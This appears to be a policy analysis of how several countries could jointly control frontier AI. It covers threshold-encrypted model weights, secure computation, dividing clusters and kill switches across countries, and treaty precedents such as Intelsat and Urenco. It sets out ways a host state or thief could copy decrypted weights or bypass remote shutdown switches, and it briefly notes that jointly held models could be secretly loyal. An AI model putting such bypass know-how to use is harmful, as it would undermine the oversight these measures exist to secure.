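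A popular chatbot also needs a huge number of copies, but they work for millions of customers rather than for one would-be dictator. Counting chips or operations doesn't reveal whom the copies serve. Keyholders would need reliable records of whose instructions the copies were following, and the firm keeps those records. Ansari rated 20 ways to govern inference and found none adequate against a state with strong technical capabilities that runs the model itself.

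Scher and Thiergart say that monitoring every copy of a deployed model is critical to many policy goals, but difficult because the monitors have to know that each copy exists. They suggest keeping the weights inside one closely watched data centre so that no copies exist elsewhere.

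## Model weights that several parties must unlock

Even if every copy of a model stays in one closely watched data centre, the centre's operator can still use the model without anyone else's permission. To prevent this, several parties would have to share control of the weights themselves. People call this "splitting the weights", but they use the phrase for three different arrangements.

Take a model with one trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. At one byte each, they fill a terabyte.

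### Splitting the key, the file or the computation

Encrypting the file and splitting only the key takes the fewest resources. The encrypted file (the ciphertext) is still a terabyte, but the key is 32 bytes. With Shamir's secret sharing, nine parties could each hold a 32-byte share, and any six could recover the key. The ciphertext can sit in ordinary cloud storage, since nobody can use it without the key. To run the model, however, somebody has to decrypt the whole file.

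The parties could instead cut up the weights and each keep a piece. If they made nine equal pieces of 111 gigabytes, all nine parties would have to cooperate, and losing one piece would ruin the model. To let any six parties assemble it, several parties would need to hold copies of the same piece. One way is to make 126 pieces, one for each possible group of five parties, and give each piece to the four parties outside its group. Any five parties would then lack exactly one piece, which any sixth party would have. But that piece is only 8 gigabytes, less than 1% of the model, and the five could probably train a replacement for far less than the cost of a new model. Applying Shamir's method to the weights themselves would fix this, but each share would be as large as the original file, so the parties would store nine terabytes to get much the same protection as nine 32-byte shares.

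In the most ambitious arrangement, the parties run the model together and nobody ever has all of it. They would have to keep cooperating for as long as they used the model.

### Releasing a key to protected hardware

The technology for the first arrangement mostly exists, because AI companies want to run their models on other people's machines without giving the weights away. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how an outside service can hold the key and release it only to a trusted execution environment. Nvidia's *Architecture Summary* sets out a similar design. Both assume that one model owner controls the key. With nine keyholders, six of whom must agree, the procedure could work like this:

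1. The developer encrypts the terabyte with a random 32-byte key. It then encrypts that key with a public key whose private half the keyholders hold in shares, and deletes the unencrypted weights and key.
2. The data centre's operator copies the ciphertext to a server and starts a loader program inside a trusted execution environment. The loader contains no secrets, so every keyholder can read its source code and check that it doesn't leak the weights.
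3. The trusted execution environment creates a fresh pair of keys for the session. The hardware signs an attestation containing the session's public key and a fingerprint of the loader.
4. Each keyholder checks the attestation and compares the fingerprint with that of a loader it has compiled for itself.
5. Keyholders who approve use their shares to partly decrypt the 32-byte key. They encrypt the results with the session's public key and send them to the loader.
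6. When six results have arrived, the loader combines them, recovers the 32-byte key, decrypts the terabyte and puts the weights into the AI chips' memory.

Usable weights exist in one place from that last step until someone clears the memory, as they did before the developer encrypted them.

The partial decryptions in step 5 work much like the pieces of a threshold signature. In the earlier toy example, two keyholders had the shares 8 and 11 of the secret 5, which they could recover as 2 × 8 − 11. In a common type of encryption called ElGamal, the ciphertext includes a number A, and anyone who can calculate A⁵ can read the message. One keyholder sends A⁸ and the other sends A¹¹. The loader squares the first and divides by the second, which gives A¹⁶ ÷ A¹¹ = A⁵. It can now read this message but hasn't learned the 5, so it can't read the next one. (With numbers of realistic size, nobody can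 work back from A⁸ to 8.)

*EigenAI* (2026) describes a similar design, although it is meant to protect users' requests rather than weights. Several servers hold shares of a private key and release them only to a trusted execution environment that passes attestation. But the environment then rebuilds the whole key in memory and erases it afterwards. Partial decryption is safer because a break-in would expose the key to one file, not the key that protects all of them.

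Splitting the key would help even a firm worried only about theft. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker who took over the owner's cloud administrator account could get access to the weights with "a simple policy edit". Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* lists a compromised key-release administrator among the dangers its design doesn't cover. If six separate organizations had to approve, the attacker would need to compromise all six.

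The procedure slows the model only slightly. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the slowdown from confidential computing on AI chips at under 7% for a model with 8 billion parameters and near zero for one with 70 billion. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) reports a higher figure, 10–20% added delay. Model size is a bigger problem. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a terabyte of weights needs at least 13 of them. The keyholders would therefore need Blackwell or later chips, whose confidential computing also covers the links between chips.

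### Computing on weights that nobody can read

Secure multi-party computation lets several computers calculate with a secret that none of them has. Suppose one of a model's weights is 5, and two computers hold the shares 12 and 10, which add up to 5 modulo 17. To multiply the weight by 3, each computer multiplies its own share by 3. They get 2 and 13 modulo 17, which add up to 15, the correct product. If the 3 is also secret, the computers have to exchange messages to do the multiplication. More complicated steps in a language model take many rounds of messages.

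Homomorphic encryption can achieve a similar result. One computer does arithmetic on encrypted numbers and produces an encrypted answer that can be read only with a key, which several parties can share. In *HE-OFT* (2026), which applies the technique to fine-tuning, nobody ever assembles the whole key, and each decryption needs a quorum. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) demonstrates joint decryption on a medical survival model, using data from three sites, all of which had to take part. The results matched an ordinary calculation to within two trillionths.

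For joint control, either technique would be much better than releasing a key. The model couldn't produce readable output without the parties' help, so a blocking group could stop it at any time by disconnecting. There would also be no readable copy of the weights to steal.

Most research on running language models on encrypted data aims to hide a user's questions from the company that answers them, not to divide control of the weights. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) and *Cerium* (2025) both state that the server holds the weights unencrypted. The fastest published times are therefore a poor guide to speed under joint control. Fan and colleagues needed 366 seconds on one H100 for a model with 8 billion parameters to process a prompt of 128 tokens (words or parts of words). Two months later, *TurboFHE*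 (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported 94.5 seconds for a similar task on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. Encrypting the weights as well would make this slower, because many multiplications that now involve one encrypted number would involve two.

Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, reviewed 62 systems of both kinds. Excluding designs with weaker protection or unusual architectures, the largest model anyone has run has 13 billion parameters, a record set in 2024. For a model with 70 billion parameters, they estimate that private inference would be 1,000 to 100,000 times slower than ordinary inference, which takes tens of milliseconds per token. The table shows their estimates for four systems. The figures come from separate papers with different hardware and security assumptions, so only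 the orders of magnitude are comparable.

| System | Who computes | Time per token, measured at 7–13 billion parameters | Projected at 70 billion | Projected at 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA | Two parties, with help from a dealer | 23–38 seconds | 2 minutes | 6 minutes |
| PUMA | Three parties | 164 seconds | 27 minutes | 2.6 hours |
| BumbleBee | Two parties | 14 minutes | 2.3 hours | 13 hours |
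| NEXUS, one query at a time | One server, using homomorphic encryption | 28 minutes | 4 hours | 23 hours |

If SIGMA's time kept growing at the same rate, the trillion-parameter model would take about 12 minutes per token, or four days for a 500-token answer. SIGMA's times also leave out preparation. At 405 billion parameters, the dealer would have to supply about 4.9 terabytes of random key material for every query, and everyone would have to trust the dealer not to help one of the parties cheat. *FuseFSS* (2026) improves on SIGMA by only about a quarter on BERT-large, a small language model from 2018, and still uses 37 gigabytes of key material to process 128 tokens.

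PUMA is closer to what nine governments would need, because three computers hold the secret shares. But *From Models to Services* (2026) notes that PUMA assumes the parties follow the protocol and only try to learn more than they should. A government that planned to break an agreement might not follow the protocol, and protecting against active cheating slows the computation. Adding parties slows it too. In *Federated Inference* (2026), a tiny neural network took 72 milliseconds with two parties and 158 with four, not counting network delay. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* (2026) reports tests with up to 63 parties, so nine may be possible. The obstacle is the size of frontier models, and these results don't suggest that anyone is close to overcoming it.

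### Models trained in pieces

A much faster approach leaves some numbers visible and is meant only to stop anyone from collecting the whole model. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) proposed models that many participants train and run together, and that no group could extract for less than the cost of training a new one. The motive was commercial, because contributors could charge for access only if nobody could take all the weights.

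*Unextractable Protocol Models*, published in May 2026 by Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues at Pluralis Research, describes a method for doing this. It divides a model into stages of consecutive layers, and each participant runs one stage and passes the results on. Someone could still see every stage by repeatedly leaving and rejoining under new names, so the method continually changes the stages in ways that cancel out.

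Suppose one stage ends by multiplying by 6 and the next begins by multiplying by 4, so together they multiply by 24. The participants double the first number and halve the second, which gives 12 and 2. The product is still 24. But someone who copied the 6 before the change and the 2 after it gets a product of 12 instead of 24. The real method uses large random matrices instead of doubling and halving, and the participants discard each matrix after using it.

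Long and colleagues changed two small models 10,000 times with almost no effect on their predictions. A change every 30 seconds added about 3% to the response time and 10% to memory use. They also combined stages from different times and tried to repair the result with further training, which took at least 60% of the computation needed to train the model from scratch.

These are good results, but the models had only about a billion parameters, and the researchers simulated all the participants on one machine. The results also assume that most participants are honest and that any attacker has a small share of the computing power. The second assumption wouldn't hold for a project with half its chips in one country. With ten stages, three copies of each and random placement, that country would have a complete set of stages about 26% of the time, and it would need only one such moment to copy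 the model. It would be safer to fix the placement so that some stages never run in that country.

Long and colleagues acknowledge another drawback of the method. If nobody can assemble the weights, nobody can inspect them either, so joint owners would find it harder to check whether a model was secretly loyal to someone.

### A copy obeys no one

Without secure multi-party computation or homomorphic encryption, chips can use weights only if the weights are readable in their memory. Anyone who can read them there can copy them, and the copy will run on any large enough set of unlocked chips. The keyholders therefore control the first decryption but not copies made afterwards, and they can't prove that no such copies exist.

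The same problem arises before the first decryption, because the developer has readable weights throughout training. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest two ways to deal with this. The developer can secure the training servers and destroy the unencrypted weights afterwards, but the keyholders would have to trust that it had done so. Or it can train the model inside trusted execution environments, so that even the owner never sees the weights. Only the second option would satisfy keyholders who distrust the developer, and it would require protected hardware across an entire training cluster.

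The best way to make copying harder is to allow decryption only inside protected hardware, with a loader that has no command for exporting weights. This should stop most hackers and disloyal employees. But as Jain and colleagues point out, chips with confidential computing restrict access to their memory without encrypting it, because encryption would slow every calculation. Someone who gets past the restriction, for instance by probing the hardware, can read the weights. Nvidia doesn't claim its design resists physical attacks, and researchers have used cheap equipment to break the security of the server processors it relies on. So this protection is weakest against the company that owns the data center and any government that can seize it.

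The operator could also erase the readable weights after each job, so that the keyholders would have to approve the next one. This would leave less time for copying the weights, but a thief needs to succeed only once. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline until someone needs it. But the 100,000-chip cluster could hold about 7,700 copies of the model at 13 chips each, and at the failure rate Meta reported, it would have more than 50 interruptions a day. The keyholders might have to come back online every half-hour. They could let one trusted execution environment pass the key to others, but then a single vote could unlock thousands of copies of the model. The loader should therefore limit the number of copies and stop them all on a fixed date unless the keyholders renew their approval.

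Changing the encryption key regularly doesn't protect copies of the weights that have already been stolen. A thief who has the old ciphertext can still decrypt it with six old shares, and a decrypted copy needs no key. Issuing new shares of the same key and destroying the old ones helps against someone who steals shares one at a time.

Limiting how fast data can leave the building is more promising. At 100 kilobytes a second, sending out a terabyte would take 116 days, which gives the keyholders time to notice. That limit still allows about 25,000 tokens of text a second, enough for an internal research project. A popular chatbot might need a million tokens a second, and at that rate a terabyte could leave in three days. The limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying out a disk, so it mainly helps against remote attackers. Customers of any chatbot can also train an imitation on its answers,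 although the imitation may be much worse.

### The two-thirds rule

MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" plan, which Forethought published in January 2026, is the most specific proposal for joint control of weights. "If technically feasible", the project would encrypt the weights and distribute parts to each founding member, and decryption would need the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

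With nine founders, that is a 6-of-9 rule, so any four could block decryption. The United States would hold one key, like each of the other founders, despite having a majority of the project's votes. The five English-speaking founders, who already share intelligence, would be one key short of unlocking the model. The other four, which MacAskill chose for their role in making chips, would have enough keys to block decryption. Six of the founders could unlock the model against American wishes and run it on the half of the project's computing power that is outside the United States.

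MacAskill doesn't say whether the "parts" are parts of the key or of the encrypted file. Splitting the key makes more sense, because nine pieces of the file would be useless unless all nine founders cooperated. A 6-of-9 rule for the key is technically feasible now. It would need careful backups, because if four founders lost their shares, nobody could ever decrypt the model.

The rule is much less certain to achieve its purpose. MacAskill wants it to guard against a US government that "takes full control of the data centres after creating AGI". By then, the model would probably be running in those data centres, because the founders would already have agreed to decrypt it. The United States wouldn't need their permission again if it could copy the weights from the running machines.

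The rule would work better with the kill switches that MacAskill also proposes. If another founder shut down the American data centres, the chips would lose the readable weights from their memory. The United States would be left with a terabyte of encrypted weights and would need five more keys to restart the model. But the shutdown would have to come before anyone copied the readable weights. The founders would also have to make sure that no readable copy survived from training, which the plan contracts out to one or more companies.

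MacAskill's draft treaty leaves out the encryption rule. It requires a two-thirds vote to release the weights, but a government that kept a full, readable copy on its own territory would not clearly violate the treaty.

The founders could strengthen the rule by always keeping some of the model's layers outside the United States, so that seizing the American data centres would capture only part of the model. Generating each token would then require a round trip across an ocean. Over 6,000 kilometres of optical fibre each way, that takes about 60 milliseconds, which would limit a single conversation to about 16 tokens a second. This is slow for a frontier model but thousands of times faster than any of the cryptographic methods.

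## Dividing AI clusters among countries

In geographically split custody, a project spreads its equipment over several countries so that no host state has all of it. The project might keep some of a model's layers abroad or, more simply, divide only the chips. The effect of dividing the chips depends on how much each country could do with its own share.

### Sufficient and insufficient sites

A site is sufficient if its host could do the whole job there without the other sites, and insufficient if the job also needs something that only the other sites have.

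Dividing a cluster into sites that can each run frontier AI alone gives more governments the chance to misuse it. In MacAskill and Hadshar's model, the chance that four leaders would all conspire is 0.16%. If each can act alone, one willing leader is enough, and the chance of having at least one is 59%. A single government breaking away would be less bad than all four conspiring, because the other three would still have their own chips and could compete with it, but it would be odd to call this arrangement joint control.

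If a cluster is divided into sites that can't run frontier AI without one another, every host country has to cooperate, but an accidental outage at any site also stops the work. If nine sites each ran 99% of the time and failed independently, all nine would be running together only 91% of the time.

Limiting each host's share of the chips is a weak way to stop it from training a frontier model alone, because a small cluster can do the same training run more slowly. A run that takes 100 days on the whole cluster would take 1,000 days for a host with a tenth of the chips. But if better methods cut the compute needed threefold each year, the host could wait a year before starting and finish in about 700 days, including the wait. It would finish sooner if it bought more chips.

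Withholding part of the model from each country is a stronger safeguard. Microsoft already divides models between the linked data centres of its "AI superfactory", according to *PowerScale* (2026), though Microsoft controls every site. The paper calls this kind of split highly inefficient and brittle over ordinary long-distance networks.

A single company can control data centres in nine countries, so location alone is weak evidence of how control is divided. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes training at many sites under one coordinator, as with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, from training to which many independent parties contribute.

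### What it costs to train across long distances

Companies train AI models at several sites mainly because few places can supply enough electricity. *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (2026) calls the practice increasingly common and gives Google's Gemini as an example.

The usual method is data parallelism, in which every site has a complete copy of the model. At each step, the sites divide a batch of text, and each works out how its share should change the weights. They exchange and combine the results before starting the next step. Each exchange is about as large as the model, and the slowest site holds up the rest.

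Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes an extreme case with 3.7 million chips at 23 sites in the eastern United States, connected by 4,800 kilometres of fibre. The model has 72 trillion parameters, or about 1.15 petabits at 16 bits each. A link of 6 petabits a second can send that in 0.19 seconds, plus 0.024 seconds for the signal to travel. Each step takes about five seconds of computing, so sending this data at each step would add at most five days to a 100-day run. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

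Putting half the chips across an ocean would be harder. Epoch AI notes that MAREA, a transatlantic cable, carries 200 terabits a second, a thirtieth of the capacity of each link in its example. Even with the whole cable, an exchange would take almost six seconds, so each step would take nearly eleven. Either half of the cluster could do the same step alone in ten seconds, so joint training would be slower unless the two sides laid many more cables or trained a smaller model. For a model with one trillion parameters, an exchange over the same cable would take less than a tenth of a second.

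Newer training methods need much less network capacity. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system in which separate groups of chips, called learners, each train their own copy of the model. At every step the learners exchange one of the model's 24 fragments through a central program while they keep computing. For a model with 5 billion parameters, two data centres and one-second steps, the researchers calculate that keeping the chips computing 90% of the time requires 104 gigabits a second with ordinary data parallelism and 1.7 with their method.

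They also trained a 12-billion-parameter model on eight learners spread across the United States, about as fast as training at a single site. Ordinary data parallelism was more than ten times slower over the same connections. The researchers call this comparison "somewhat contrived", because a large project would reserve more bandwidth in advance. The models they tested are tiny compared with frontier models.

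This work is poorly suited to joint control because it is designed to keep training going when some of the chips fail. In most of the experiments, the central program needed an update from only one of the eight learners to continue. A joint project could raise that minimum so that training stopped whenever a country withdrew. But the minimum is a software setting, and a host with a complete copy of the model could change it or train without the central program.

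A host could also replace the chips it lost. Douillard and colleagues mixed two types of Google chip in one run without losing quality, and added distant chips to other runs already under way. In one test, quadrupling the available learners for half of the computation cut the training time by 38%.

### Half the chips in the United States

MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" plan, published by Forethought, would place 50% of the joint project's data centres in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. The US share is partly meant to make the plan attractive to the US government. MacAskill also expects electricity to be cheaper and easier to expand in the US than in most of the other founding countries.

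Losing the other countries' chips would not deter a government that wanted sole control. Suppose the project owned the 100,000 chips of the running example. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take 29 days on all of them and 58 days on the American half. If the United States broke away halfway through with a copy of the partly trained model, it would need about a month to finish instead of two weeks. If the model was already complete, the American chips could still do the work of about 420,000 people.

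MacAskill suggests that the project's training runs be, for example, three or ten times as large as anyone would otherwise attempt. If the project's clusters grew in proportion, the American half alone would be 1.5 to 5 times as large as the biggest cluster that would exist without it.

So the siting rule slows a defecting host by a factor of about two, provided the host has the weights and its chips are free to run. To stop the host, the other founders would need to deny it the weights or keep its chips from running. The rule also means that if the United States broke away, the other founders would still have half the chips and perhaps a copy of the model. But the draft treaty would let the project put that entire half in one other country, which would leave the remaining seven founders with no chips.

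### A stop switch in another country

MacAskill would give every founding member's leaders access to kill switches to guard against a breakaway. He doesn't explain how the switches would work, and his draft treaty includes the siting rule but not the switches.

If Japan wanted to shut down a data centre in Virginia, the United States could block the command by cutting the cables into the building. The switch would therefore have to work like Petrie's operating licences, which stop the chips when no approval arrives. The founders would probably allow a grace period so that a damaged cable didn't shut down half the project.

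That period would also help a defector. In one week, 50,000 chips can do about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. Copying a terabyte of weights at one gigabyte a second would take just 17 minutes, and the United States could then run the model on other chips. Replacing the 50,000 chips that the switch had disabled would take only 0.25% of the world's AI compute.

The switch also has to control something the host can't quickly rewire. A remote-controlled circuit breaker would be cheap, but the host's electricians could probably bypass it within hours. A lock inside each chip would be much harder to bypass, but nobody has built a jointly controlled one. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) say in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that remote technical controls are at an early stage, and they would start with inspectors who have continuous physical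 access to the chips.

A shutdown switch that only some hosts can bypass may be worse than no switch. MacAskill's wording implies that American leaders could also shut down the data centres abroad. If the United States had secretly prepared a way to bypass the switches on its own territory, it could turn off the other founders' half and keep its own running, leaving it with a monopoly. The founders could guard against this by regularly testing that every site stops, although each test would interrupt the work and a host could reconnect its chips afterwards.

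### Estonia's servers in Luxembourg

A treaty can forbid a host country from interfering with another state's computers. The best precedent is Estonia's "data embassy", a room of servers in Luxembourg that would keep the Estonian state working if it lost its systems at home. According to Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data*, Estonia didn't want to be the first to test in court whether the Vienna Convention, the treaty that protects embassies, also covers data held abroad. It therefore negotiated a separate agreement, which the two countries signed in June 2017.

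Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi No 7185* (2017), the bill to approve Estonia's agreement to keep equipment and data in Luxembourg, includes the agreement's text. No Luxembourg official may enter the premises without Estonia's approval. The equipment is immune from every form of legal process, and nobody may search or requisition the data. Luxembourg must protect the site as well as it protects its own. Either country can end the agreement only with 24 months' notice, and Luxembourg must then return the equipment to Estonia alone.

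e-Estonia's *data embassy* says the site can run Estonia's most critical services, so the protection covers working systems as well as stored files. Monaco opened a similar site in July 2021, according to luxembourg.public.lu's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*.

Under the agreement, Luxembourg's law still applies to the site where international and EU law leave room for it. The bill's explanatory notes state that the site is not legally an embassy and that its staff get no immunity. Estonia's chief information officer overstated the agreement when telling Euronews (2019) that "it's our territory, our jurisdiction".

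An AI project could copy much of this agreement, and the 24-month notice period would give it ample time to move chips out of a country. But the terms on emergencies and disputes would cause trouble. Luxembourg may presume that it has Estonia's approval to enter in a fire or another emergency that endangers safety. A government that wanted to seize an AI cluster could claim, perhaps correctly, that the model inside was such an emergency. Disputes go to three arbitrators, and each side has two months to appoint its own, which is long enough for the American half of the running example's cluster to finish a run of 10²⁶ operations.

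Immunity can also work against joint control. Estonia has sole control of its servers in Luxembourg, and Luxembourg can't inspect them. If the United States had the same rights over a data centre in Japan, the site would in effect be American. To avoid this, the joint project itself would have to hold the immunity, and every founder would need a right of entry.

Even without any immunity, a home state may be able to reach computers abroad through the companies that run them. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires communications and cloud providers under American jurisdiction to comply with valid legal orders for data they control, even if they store it in another country. The act covers the disclosure of data and gives no general power to start or stop a computation, but the US government can put pressure on American companies in other ways. Its export controls, for example, led Anthropic to disable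 two models.

MacAskill names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as possible contractors, and all three are American or have an American parent. If one of these companies administered every site remotely, the United States might be able to get the weights from a data centre in Germany without sending anyone there. To prevent this, the other founding countries would need to own the equipment on their territory, as Estonia owns its servers, and employ the people who have the passwords.

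### A few jointly supervised sites

The opposite approach is to bring the chips together. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would require any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to be in a declared and monitored facility. Countries would have 120 days to move their clusters there. They would have to keep the number of sites small enough to monitor practically, and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

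The treaty would ban training above 10²⁴ operations. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be on site and approve the run in writing before it started. This is a two-of-two start permission that relies on people instead of locked chips. The treaty is meant to prevent superintelligence, so its limits rule out all frontier training, but a joint project could use the same procedure with higher limits.

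Having fewer sites makes this kind of supervision much easier. Filling one post around the clock takes about five people. If each of nine founders wanted one inspector on duty at all times at each site, a single site would need 45 people, and the 23 sites in Epoch AI's example would need more than 1,000. Inspectors could also watch for copied disks and rewired switches, which a government can't do from another continent.

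Concentrating chips in a few large sites still leaves the host country with an advantage. Under the draft treaty, each country's chips stay on its own territory, and Scher and colleagues accept that their methods for detecting secret violations wouldn't prevent open ones. They rely partly on such sites being easier for other countries to watch and, in a crisis, attack.

Small hidden clusters are another weakness. The treaty counts separate groups of chips as one cluster if the links between them exceed 25 gigabits a second or if the groups work on the same job. Douillard and colleagues' method needs far less bandwidth than that for small models, so inspectors could not rely on link speed and would have to find out whether the chips were working on the same job.

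If all the chips were in one country, a host that expelled the inspectors would have the whole cluster and could finish in 29 days instead of 58. More importantly, the other founders would have no chips left. But scattering the chips over dozens of sites would make inspection expensive and add little protection.

A handful of large sites in different countries, each with inspectors from all the founders, looks better than either extreme. The founders could check each run before it started, without waiting for new chips, and most of them would still have working equipment if one host broke away. Each site would probably still be large enough to run frontier AI alone, though, so the founders would have to prevent any one country from getting the complete weights.

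## Joint ownership by several countries

Several countries could own an AI project together without locking any chips or splitting any keys. Governments have jointly owned uranium plants and communications satellites. A country with shares gets part of the profits, and a country with votes helps decide what the project does. But the country that operates a facility has the building, the staff and the passwords, so it can run the machines whatever the others decide.

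Suppose three countries each owned a third of the firm in the running example, and one of them hosted and ran all 100,000 chips. The host could start a training run even if both partners voted against it. They could stop the run only if the host respected the vote or needed something from them to carry it out.

### Eurodif

Eurodif was a French-led consortium for enriching uranium, which means concentrating the kind of uranium atom that reactors and bombs use. In the 1970s France held 28% of the shares, Italy 25%, and Belgium and Spain 11% each, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*. The remaining 25% belonged to Sofidif, a company owned 60% by France and 40% by Iran, which gave Iran an indirect 10% stake in Eurodif.

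Iran's influence was probably even smaller than its stake. If votes followed shares, France could use its majority in Sofidif to direct Sofidif's whole 25%. With its own 28%, France would then control 53% of the votes, although its economic interest was only 43%.

The shah's government also lent $1 billion for the project in 1974. After the 1979 revolution, Iran repudiated its nuclear agreements with France. The law report *Islamic Republic of Iran and Others v. Société Eurodif and Others* (2021) records that French companies claimed compensation and tried to seize the loan repayments. Iran's official news agency announced a first repayment of $330 million in November 1986, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986). The two countries did not settle until the end of 1991, and the Arms Control Association puts the total repayment at $1.6 billion including interest.

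By July 1991 Iran wanted the uranium after all. Its foreign minister reportedly asked for some at the last moment, which held up the settlement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iranian Request for Uranium Brings Talks With France to a Halt*. France replied that the supply contract had expired in 1990. Eurodif never delivered any nuclear fuel to Iran.

Iran had cancelled first, so France didn't simply cheat a shareholder. But once the partners fell out, Iran could pursue its money through courts and diplomacy but had no way to get uranium out of a plant in France. The arrangement restrained Iran, but nothing comparable restrained France. Nuclear consortia can spread dangerous technology to their members, but the Washington Institute says that Eurodif did not. France kept the plant and the know-how, so Iran couldn't use its shares to learn how to enrich uranium alone. A country with a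 10% share of an AI project abroad could likewise receive no computing and wait twelve years after a dispute for a refund.

### Intelsat

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how Intelsat, which built the first worldwide system of communications satellites, gave its members votes as well as shares. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed interim agreements in 1964. Votes depended on expected use of the system, which gave the United States 60.1%. New members could get at most 17% between them, and the American share could never fall below 50.5%.

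For fourteen kinds of important decision, the United States needed the support of members with another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so at least some Europeans had to agree. On some of these matters, including budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement dropped to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days, so the Europeans could delay a decision but not block it permanently. Members took most decisions unanimously, which makes it hard to tell how much the voting rules restrained anyone.

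The United States also operated the system through COMSAT, a private company that Congress had created for the purpose. COMSAT had ordered the first satellite before the agreements existed. The voting rule stopped the United States from making important decisions alone in Intelsat's name. A more basic restraint was that an international satellite call needs a ground station at each end, so foreign governments had to build stations or let Americans build them. This restraint doesn't apply to an AI cluster, which needs no equipment in another country.

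American control declined because the interim agreements required the members to negotiate new ones. Talks began in 1969, and the new agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40% and transferred management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself by 1979. The United States had expected to lose influence and accepted this because it cared most about the early decisions, such as which type of satellite to use, and it got the type it wanted.

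The draft treaty for MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" also starts with an interim arrangement, but the members could put off making a permanent one until five years after AGI or 2045, whichever came first. That would be a poor time to ask the leading country for concessions, because AGI might make the country that controls it much stronger. In the negotiations on Intelsat, by contrast, the United States expected its bargaining position to weaken as satellite technology spread. Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to trade away later influence if it expects its dominance to grow.

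Intelsat also did not remain the only satellite system. The interim agreements banned regional systems, but the agreements of 1973 set out a procedure for creating them. The Soviet Union launched a small rival system in 1971, and armed forces had their own satellites. Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for over a decade, then lost business to regional systems and fibre-optic cables until its members privatized it in 2001. Separate military systems did little harm to a telephone network, but a joint AI project that excluded military systems would not cover some of the most dangerous users.

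### Urenco

Urenco comes closest to joint control. It grew out of the Treaty of Almelo, which Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed in 1970 to develop gas centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it fast. The treaty, reprinted in the UK government's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971), entitles each country to an equal interest in the joint companies and a vote on a Joint Committee that decides everything unanimously. This is a 3-of-3 rule, so any one government can block a decision.

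Exports of equipment, transfers of information outside the three countries, the sites of major plants and changes in ownership all need the committee's approval. The committee can also issue binding directives to the companies. The governments may not exploit centrifuges commercially outside the partnership. A government that wants to start a new commercial research programme must first offer it to the joint companies, and can go ahead alone only if they haven't accepted within four months. The companies may not produce weapons-grade uranium for bombs, and European and international inspection systems check that they don't.

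The treaty therefore barred each government from doing several things alone, such as selling centrifuges to a fourth country. It relied on law and inspection and put no physical lock on the plants. If a government had seized a plant on its own territory, its partners could have asked for arbitration, but that government could have refused "on security grounds". A government could nearly always claim such grounds in a dispute over a frontier AI system. Any partner could also leave after ten years with one year's notice, although the rules on weapons, inspections and secrecy would continue until the partners made new arrangements.

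The ban on separate programmes covers only commercial work. An AI treaty with the same wording would let each member train its own military models.

When France wanted to use Urenco's centrifuges, the governments put the technology in a company separate from the firms that use it. The Treaty of Cardiff (2005), reprinted in the UK government's *Collaboration in Centrifuge Technology* (2007), covers this company, which develops and manufactures the machines. Urenco and the French firm Areva each own half of it, according to a later agreement published by the UK government, but they compete with each other to sell enrichment. Owning shares does not give either firm access to classified information. A committee of the four governments supervises the manufacturer and again decides unanimously. Any French plant that uses the machines must stay under international inspection.

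An AI project could copy this arrangement by giving its owners answers from the model instead of the weights. That would restrain the owners but not the data centre's operator.

Urenco's worst failure was the leak of its centrifuge designs to Pakistan through A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer. Votes on the Joint Committee could not stop a theft. Khan later ran a black-market network that sold to Iran, and the Congressional Research Service's *Managing the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* includes those sales among the failures of thirty years of effort to limit access to enrichment. Stolen model weights would be quicker to exploit than stolen centrifuge designs, because a country with the designs still has to build the machines.

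CERN, the European physics laboratory, is a popular model for international AI projects, but we can learn little from it about restraining a partner. It publishes its science, so a member gains little by stealing or monopolizing the results. Bostrom (2025) points out in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that espionage is not an issue in fundamental physics but could be critical for AGI.

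### Counting the votes in "Intelsat for AGI"

MacAskill's plan, published by Forethought, would give the United States 52% of the equity and the eight other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries "in good standing", meaning those that haven't attacked the project's members or tried to train models above 10²⁷ operations without its permission. Half of this would be split equally and half in proportion to population, so China would receive a little under 1% for staying in good standing. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23% in stages, but only countries would get votes.

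Most decisions need a simple majority of votes. The United States has 52%, so it can pass or block them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). The United States can block these too, because the other members have at most 48% of the votes.

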